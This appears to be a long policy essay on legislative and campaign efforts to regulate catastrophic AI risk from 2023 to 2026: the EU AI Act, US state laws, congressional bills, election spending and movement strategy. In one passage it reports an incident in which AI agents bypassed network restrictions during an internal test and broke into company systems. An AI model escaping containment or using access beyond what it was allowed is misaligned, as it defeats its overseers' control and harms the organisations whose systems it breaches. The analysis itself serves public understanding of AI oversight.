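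The European Union passed the AI Act, which Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei championed and steered through the European Parliament. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect their own AI companies, but the final law kept them. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could fine companies from August 2026. Most of the Act deals with other matters, such as the use of AI in hiring and policing.

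### Biden and Trump

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before Sunak's summit. It required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order defined dangerous models partly by whether they could evade human control or help people make biological weapons. It also covered jobs, civil rights, privacy and immigration, so Biden championed AI policy in general more than this issue. Because it was an order rather than a law, Donald Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

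Trump is pivotal to any federal law because he can veto it. On 14 September 2026, two days after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, Trump wrote that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX". Later that month he signed an accord with the leaders of six technology companies. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation.

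Trump's actions have gone further than his post suggests. He signed an order earlier in 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new models, according to Roll Call. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and describes the administration's practice as already close to approving models before release. Trump therefore accepts some testing but opposes a law that would require it. The companies or a later president could abandon these arrangements as easily as Trump abandoned Biden's.

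### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, championed two bills on catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. A change of champion or governor therefore cannot explain the different outcomes.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
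| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of one | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
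| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

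For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The change in developers' duties was more important. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care, while SB 53 lets it fine a developer that publishes no framework or breaks its own. The developer largely decides what that framework requires.

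Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller models might be just as dangerous. That concern can't be the main reason he changed his mind and signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models. A more likely reason is that SB 53 required much less of an industry that matters to California's economy. SB 1047 was opposed by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

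Newsom also had more political cover the second time. After the veto he asked a group of academics to advise him, and their June 2025 report favoured more transparency from developers. Wiener then expanded SB 53, originally a bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to follow the report. This resembles the "strategic adaptation" that McCammon found in the campaigns that won jury service for women fastest. But the bill's content, the companies' attitude and the expert advice all changed within a year, so we can't tell how much each contributed to Newsom's decision.

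### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's governor also weakened a bill before accepting it. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, championed the RAISE Act with Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul, the pivotal official, signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act drops the ban on release and caps fines at $3 million, but still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Hochul signed it even though Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

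The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, lists it with the laws of California and New York and notes that it requires annual independent audits of developers from 2028. Wiener had to give up that requirement in California, so Illinois went further than California. Connecticut took a narrower approach, focusing on whistleblowers and companies' internal channels for employees to report risks.

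Manny Rutinel, a Democratic state representative in Colorado, was a sponsor of the state's 2024 AI Act. That law concerns discrimination when companies use AI to make decisions about jobs, housing or loans, so sponsoring it doesn't show that he champions catastrophic-risk policy, though he may well sympathise with the cause.

### Congress before the 2026 elections

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were the first senators to champion rules for AI developers. They held hearings in 2023 at which scientists warned of catastrophe, and that September they published an outline of a law that would have required licences for advanced models and protected consumers and children. In April 2023 another group, including Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, introduced a narrow bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without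 a human decision.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was sympathetic to concerns about catastrophic AI risk and held a pivotal position. In 2023 he invited experts to a series of private forums, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research but proposed no binding safety law.

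In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to a federal testing programme before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would study loss of control, weapons, and effects on civil liberties and jobs. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators wrote to congressional leaders a year later asking for a vote.

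Several more bills appeared in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into another company's systems. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page draft in June that, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), mixed rules for the most advanced models with provisions on fraud, workforce training and data centres' energy use. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, concentrates on catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases in which the model helps someone develop or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious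 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The duties in the FRONTIER Act depend on a company's revenue and AI spending. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor each year. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending also needs an assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

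The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $5 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model could pass. But the assessors would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and no one has a reliable way to measure it.

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that a company offers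 to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI more capable than people and pause advanced development until Congress creates an agency to oversee it. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to break into secured systems. If any one criterion were enough, the ban might cover existing systems.

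Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, champions AI legislation, but catastrophic risk is only one of his concerns. He published a framework in July. One part, which he calls the SAFE AI Act, would have a federal standards agency test models and would ban software designed to bypass their safety controls. The rest deals with matters such as AI agents' access to online platforms. He has also proposed a fund for retraining workers and new conditions on tax breaks for data centres.

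The officials with the most power over the Senate's agenda worked on a different bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced an AI accountability bill in 2023, and by September 2026 they were revising it with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, drafts would have made companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, which include much more than catastrophes. Cruz was an unlikely partner because in 2025 he had championed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill.

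On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. These were probably the negotiations between Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz. If so, the bill with the best-placed sponsors got no further than the others.

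### Action after the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and began preparing bills for January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen House members. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the outgoing Congress ended on 3 January, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

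Beyer, the California Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of a new bill on 19 November and a draft soon afterwards. It is also called the SAFE AI Act but is unrelated to Warner's. Hashim and colleagues, who write for a newsletter that favours strong regulation, consider it the strongest of the new bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. A federal agency could limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Companies would also be liable for harm that their models did to others without being told to.

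Most of these provisions would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but Trump appoints the secretary.

On 3 December Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had written in September that he had been hearing for years about an existential threat to humankind, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026) he asked whether Congress was asleep at the wheel.

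Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The original would have stopped states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require companies to disclose when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on by early December, though the two were still talking.

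| Bill | Lead sponsors | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Mainly catastrophic risk, with some on jobs and civil liberties | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Catastrophic risk | Original in House committees; Trahan revising it without Obernolte |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Catastrophic risk | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
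| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Catastrophic risk | Casar still promoting it on 30 November |
| Warner's framework | Warner (D) | Model testing, AI agents | Published in July |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), Cruz (R) | Harms from AI in general | Talks apparently stalled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Catastrophic risk | Discussion draft |
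| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Catastrophic risk | Introduced on 3 December |

The lead sponsors in the table count as champions. Cosponsors are better described as sympathetic. They include Scott Peters, a California Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, who both joined the original FRONTIER Act. None of the bills had become law, and AP found no consensus on which ideas a final version would contain.

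### What opponents argue

Trump's main arguments are economic growth and competition with China. In a September post, he claimed that President Xi Jinping would do nothing to hold AI back and predicted that AI would do more for the economy than oil or the internet. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones could catch up, and the world might face the same dangers under a government that Americans trust less. Some supporters of regulation share part of this worry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves but opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The competition argument is strongest against the Sanders–Casar ban and weakest against a duty to report incidents, which takes little time away from research.

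Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker until January, had a key role because he controlled what the House voted on. He said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation or "smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess without acting. Burdensome rules could also protect the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers and auditors. Most of the bills address this by exempting smaller developers.

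Another objection is that a company selling one model nationwide may have to satisfy California, New York and Illinois, each with its own deadlines and reports. Obernolte and Peters used this argument in favour of the FRONTIER Act, so it supports a federal law as long as that law replaces the state ones. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, replied in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

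This dispute may be the hardest to settle because the same clause gains some votes but loses others. Lieu would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Republicans who want one national standard have less reason to support a bill that allows fifty different ones. Maloy is an exception because she wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards.

Some opponents doubt that the risk is real. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, and estimates of the risk rest on judgement, not on past cases. A sceptic can reasonably ask why Congress should impose costs now to prevent something that may never happen. Trump's word "hoax" goes further, because it implies that people raising the alarm don't believe it. That is hard to reconcile with warnings from the leaders of AI companies, which would bear much of the cost of regulation, though large companies can also gain from rules that smaller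 rivals struggle to meet.

### More champions, fewer of them in charge

The number of champions has grown since 2023, but the most powerful ones have left office.

| | End of 2023 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of Britain and the United States | Sunak and Biden, champions | Keir Starmer's party had promised a law in 2024 but his government introduced none; Trump opposes binding rules |
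| State catastrophic-risk laws | None | California, New York and Illinois, and a narrower one in Connecticut |
| Members of Congress leading bills or outlines mainly to regulate developers' catastrophic risks | Hawley and Blumenthal, with an outline | Twelve, on six bills |

Four of the twelve are Republicans, seven are Democrats, and Sanders is an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. This count excludes Warner and the senators behind the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill, whose proposals are broader, and the sponsors of the 2023 bill on nuclear weapons. It also doesn't measure how much each official did. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and some of the twelve may have done so mainly to respond to the news.

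In 2023, Sunak and Biden used their own authority to hold a summit, create a testing institute and issue an executive order that was later revoked. None of the twelve officials could act on their own authority in 2026, and none decided which bills reached the floor of either chamber of Congress. Thune controlled the Senate floor and Cruz controlled an important committee, but both would lose those positions in January.

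Some champions will be better placed in the new Congress. Lieu will help set the House Democrats' agenda, Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee, and Wiener will take Pelosi's old seat. But Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, and Schumer will mostly decide what comes to a vote. Jeffries had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer had not said whether he wanted a joint House-Senate committee, and any bill Congress passed would still go to Trump.

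## What the model implies for AI risk

From January 2027, campaigners on catastrophic AI risk will face friendlier leaders in both chambers of Congress and a president who still opposes binding rules. The mediation model should be useful in a mixed case like this because, in the model, the kind of pressure a movement needs depends on the officials it faces.

### The five conditions since 2023

The scores for December 2026 can test the model in a way that the scores for pensions and civil rights could not, because nobody yet knows whether Congress will pass a law in 2027.

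| | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable government | Partly | No | No, but partly from January |
| Issue on the agenda | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Strong organisation | No | No | Money and expertise, few members |
| Credible claims | Partly | Partly | To many voters, not to Trump |
| Assertive action | None | Beginning | Some, through campaign money |
| Federal result | Executive order, since revoked | Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws | Not yet known |

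At the end of 2023 Democrats held the presidency and the Senate, and Republicans held the House. Two years later Republicans held all three. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) described a president on the industry's side and a Republican Party openly split over whether to stop states from regulating AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 from January 2027, and 56 Senate seats to 44.

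With those majorities, Democrats can pass a bill in the House but can't make it law. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so they need four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seems to have been using the word as a new name for all AI. His administration has also ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

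AI risk reached the agenda in 2023 through hearings, Schumer's forums and an open letter. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In 2025 Congress argued mostly about whether to override the states. AI risk returned in 2026 with far more bills, but an issue can stay on the agenda for years without producing a law. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton that Congress debated social media after 2016 and never passed meaningful rules.

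Organisation is the weakest of the five. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most advanced models. Its British branch drew "hundreds" to a London march on 21 November 2026, according to *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026). A march there in February drew just over 300. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people came to the rally on 17 September, when alarm about AI was near its peak. By comparison, the Tea Party's first national rallies drew at least 440,000.

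ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, mainly lobbies legislators. Its founder, Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that it has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. RedState's hostile article *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026) quotes Time as reporting that ControlAI wrote a similar British bill and consulted on the American one. Skill at drafting bills helps when a political opportunity arises, but ControlAI can't give a senator from Iowa much reason to fear losing Iowans' support. Skocpol would expect a group without local branches to have little influence on Congress.

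Claims that AI is dangerous have become more credible to the public, partly because company leaders now make them too. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But Trump calls the danger a hoax, and campaigners disagree about whether to ask for audits, a pause or a permanent ban.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Until 2025 no member of Congress had much reason to fear losing a seat over AI. The AI industry was the first to change that. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter AI rules, followed in November 2025.

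| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state ones | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent funders | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other AI safety advocates |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
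| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The results and spending come from NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own spending figure. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists the main donors to Leading the Future.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who championed New York's RAISE Act and ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%, with most votes counted. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting Lasher, so the two sides' outside spending was about even.

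The primary is hard to read as a victory for the industry. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and he was the favourite before Leading the Future got involved. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote, possibly because the attacks made him famous. Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates' chances fell. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from the AI companies on either side.

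Leading the Future also lost support because of the attack. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, distanced himself. In November the Republican it had backed with more than $4.1 million lost the Senate race in South Carolina. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

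### Why the win counts prove little

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but both groups could have had these win rates without changing any votes. A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future had 41, and many of its candidates held safe seats. By late October, the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

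If all 17 of Public First's candidates had been in even races and its money had made no difference, ten or more would still have won about 31% of the time. The Democratic landslide would have improved the odds for the Democrats among them. Scott Wiener won in San Francisco, where Democrats nearly always win. Manny Rutinel won a closely divided Colorado district in a year when his party did well almost everywhere. Both will bring expertise to the House, but neither victory shows that voters rewarded a position on AI or that Public First's money was decisive.

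Primaries are a better place to look, because a national swing towards one party can't decide them. Public First backed Bores and Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Foushee narrowly won her North Carolina primary and Bores lost his, but two races are too few to draw a conclusion from.

The networks may matter more for the bills they discourage than for the races they win. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might drop an AI bill, and a count of winners would not show it. But Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, and he came out for state rules that its funders oppose.

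Neither network is a movement in the sense used here, because a few rich donors supply most of the money and ordinary people play little part. Public First can pay for advertisements, but it can't deliver voters as the Anti-Saloon League did.

### What voters said about AI

Polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered in November. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI drove 1% of votes, the least of any issue he offered. The Cato Institute, which is sceptical of regulation, cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as their most important issue.

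Both findings can be true, because a voter can call five issues "major" but only one "most important". Voters who rated AI an important issue were more likely to vote Democratic in the states that Cato discusses. Some of them may have chosen their party for other reasons and then agreed that its issues mattered.

Even 1% of voters could frighten a legislator. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 1% is 3,000 people, and if they all switched sides the margin would change by 6,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. But they would have to agree on what they wanted and be willing to change parties over it. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters said they wanted more regulation of AI, but campaigners haven't organised that support into votes, a weakness the nuclear freeze campaign shared.

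### What the July break-in did

Campaign groups caused few of the events that pushed AI risk back up the agenda in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions during an internal test and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. In September, an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by 2030. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for a slower pace. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that by 16 September lawmakers were saying they were more willing to regulate.

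Obernolte and Trahan had released their long draft in June, so the break-in can't have started their work, but it may have persuaded them to concentrate on catastrophic risk in the shorter bill they introduced on 23 July. The Sanders–Casar ban came in late September, after all these events, but ControlAI had been circulating its own draft for months. That fits Kingdon's account, in which a group with a proposal ready can use an opening it did not create. The campaigners' clearest contribution is therefore to the content of the Sanders–Casar ban, which is probably the bill least likely to pass.

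We can't tell from this sequence whether Congress acts only when there is both a dramatic incident and a campaign. In 2025 the groups were active but there was no such incident, and Congress did little about catastrophic risk. In 2026 there were both, and the number of bills grew sharply. No year had an incident without a campaign, but so many officials reacted directly to the break-in and the companies' warnings that Congress would probably have produced several of these bills without the campaign.

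Campaigners may have contributed indirectly to the warnings of September 2026. Researchers and writers had argued for years that advanced AI could escape human control, and some people who now run or work at AI companies took up that concern. But they mostly persuaded other specialists and did not mobilise the public, so any influence they had would be evidence for the power of ideas among experts more than for the power of protest.

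In Birmingham and Selma, organisers chose where and when to provoke a confrontation. Campaigners on AI can't choose when the next incident will happen, but they can prepare a bill, a list of undecided senators, and constituents who will call those senators the week it does.

### Whether anger over data centres helps

Voters were much more decisive about data centres than about AI models. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, while Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed. Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in *A generative election* (Merchant,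 2026).

Some of this anger has already carried over to catastrophic risk. William Lawrence won a Michigan House seat after campaigning mainly against local data centres, and he also called for a pause in AI development. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is collecting signatures for the Sanders–Casar ban. Unlike PauseAI, groups like this have supporters who already know how to pressure local officials.

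But most of these votes were about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A legislator can satisfy those voters by making data centres pay for their own power, without requiring any model to be tested. Worries about jobs could similarly lead to retraining money or a tax on AI companies. The White House's proposals, published in March, cover children, electricity costs and training workers to use AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* expects bills on children's online safety and chip exports to have the best chance. If Congress passes those first, its members can tell voters that they have dealt with AI.

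The anger therefore probably helps to get AI onto the agenda but shifts the focus of bills away from catastrophe. It could also slow the most advanced AI by limiting the computing power available to train it. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned American data-centre capacity. Newton replies that companies can build in other states or countries, so the effect on risk could be small.

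### What each view recommends for 2027

The rival theories agree that campaigners should prepare for the new Congress, but they recommend different work.

| View | Advice | Prediction for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation, where officials are friendly | Support existing champions with modest lobbying and rallies | Democratic leaders bring a bill to the floor without mass protest |
| Mediation, where they are not | Threaten what pivotal Republicans value, above all their seats | No major law unless that threat becomes real |
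| Disruption | Withdraw something the companies or government need | Concessions follow strikes or blockades, even under Trump |
| Public opinion | Make voters care more, not just agree | A law follows if AI becomes a top issue, whatever the groups do |
| Creating allies | Win primaries and a place in a party's coalition | Little law before 2029, more afterwards if the right president wins |

The mediation model implies different tactics for different officials. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, already wants independent audits before companies release models, so a large protest aimed at her would waste effort. Hawley sponsors his own bill, and if he voted to end a filibuster, Democrats would need three more Republicans. Campaigners would do best to seek those three among senators who face close races in 2028 or have already criticised the industry.

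Trump is harder to pressure because he can't run for president again. Campaigners could appeal to other things he values, such as the stock market, his reputation and his party's chances in 2028. Or they could attach a small measure to a bill he needs, as arms-control supporters did with limits on nuclear testing in 1992.

Picketing an AI company's office looks like a weak form of disruption, because the picketers aren't withholding anything from the company. Its employees are in a much stronger position because they are hard to replace, and OpenAI's employees have already helped persuade Brockman to withhold $25 million. A refusal to work on a dangerous model would be closer to what Piven and Cloward had in mind, although they wrote about poor people rather than AI engineers.

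Advocates of opinion work have taken the nuclear freeze as their model. Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, notes that the campaign began with one simple demand on the ballot in three Massachusetts state senate districts, where 59% of voters approved it even though Reagan had carried those districts. The group Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign along the same lines. Conservatives such as Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, scorn the comparison. The stronger reason for caution is that the freeze movement, despite its size, never won binding policy. Local ballots would still give campaigners evidence of support in particular districts, which national polls can't provide.

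Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first months of 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it. The National Law Review article predicts hearings first and says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. The mediation model supports the second forecast more, because there is neither a friendly president nor a mass organisation. It still allows for smaller gains, such as a requirement to report incidents.

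### Observations that could separate the theories

Researchers could record now how each of the 44 Republican senators stands on mandatory testing, then track who changes position. If those who change face strong local campaigns and close races, that would support the mediation model. If they come from the states where concern about AI is highest, with or without a campaign, that would support Burstein's view. If senators from very different states all change within days of a new incident, the incident is probably the cause. Only a few senators are likely to change position, so the pattern would have to be very clear.

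If Democratic leaders pass a bill through the House in the spring with only small rallies in support, that would fit equally well with the advice to apply limited pressure and with the view that only party control matters. To tell the two apart, researchers would need evidence that a campaign group changed the bill's text or got it a vote earlier than leaders had planned.

The evidence that disruption works would be stronger if companies or officials gave way soon after staff refused to work, but not when staff made similar complaints without refusing. Evidence that creating allies works would take longer to appear. Wiener and Rutinel would have to change what their colleagues do, not just vote as another Democrat in the same seat would have.

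A failed bill in 2027 would be weak evidence against the mediation model, because the model predicts failure when important conditions are missing. A major law signed by Trump without a larger movement behind it would count against the model. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as "major". A law requiring government testing of AI models before release could reasonably qualify, while a reporting duty would be a modest gain.

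### Where the comparison is weak

The pension movement's beneficiaries knew who they were, and each could expect a payment. A law that prevents an AI catastrophe would benefit nearly everyone, including people not yet born, but nobody would receive an identifiable personal benefit. People near a proposed data centre are easier to organise because they know what they stand to lose. The collective-benefit standard is also hard to apply when experts disagree about whether a measure helps, as they do about a pause in AI development.

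The AI industry is a rich opponent that partly supports the cause. Anthropic helps fund Public First and tells prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, says the company is also preparing to raise more than $100 billion from those investors. A movement that relies on industry money may find it easier to ask for audits than for a ban. Both election networks promote AI and differ mainly over how to regulate it.

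The companies' support still has some value. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that each company could accept a general slowdown but fears losing customers and researchers if it slows down first. In Luders's terms, a law that binds every company at once lowers each one's concession costs, as desegregating together did for the Nashville stores. Companies may therefore resist pressure to act alone but accept a rule that covers their rivals, at least within one country.

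AI campaigners may also have much less time than the historical movements did. The Anti-Saloon League, for example, needed more than two decades to get a dry Congress. According to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as early as 2027. If that is right, a friendlier president in 2029 could come too late, and building local branches or joining a party would take too long to help. But nobody can reliably predict when the danger will arrive, and campaigners who name a year that passes without incident could lose the credibility they have only recently gained.
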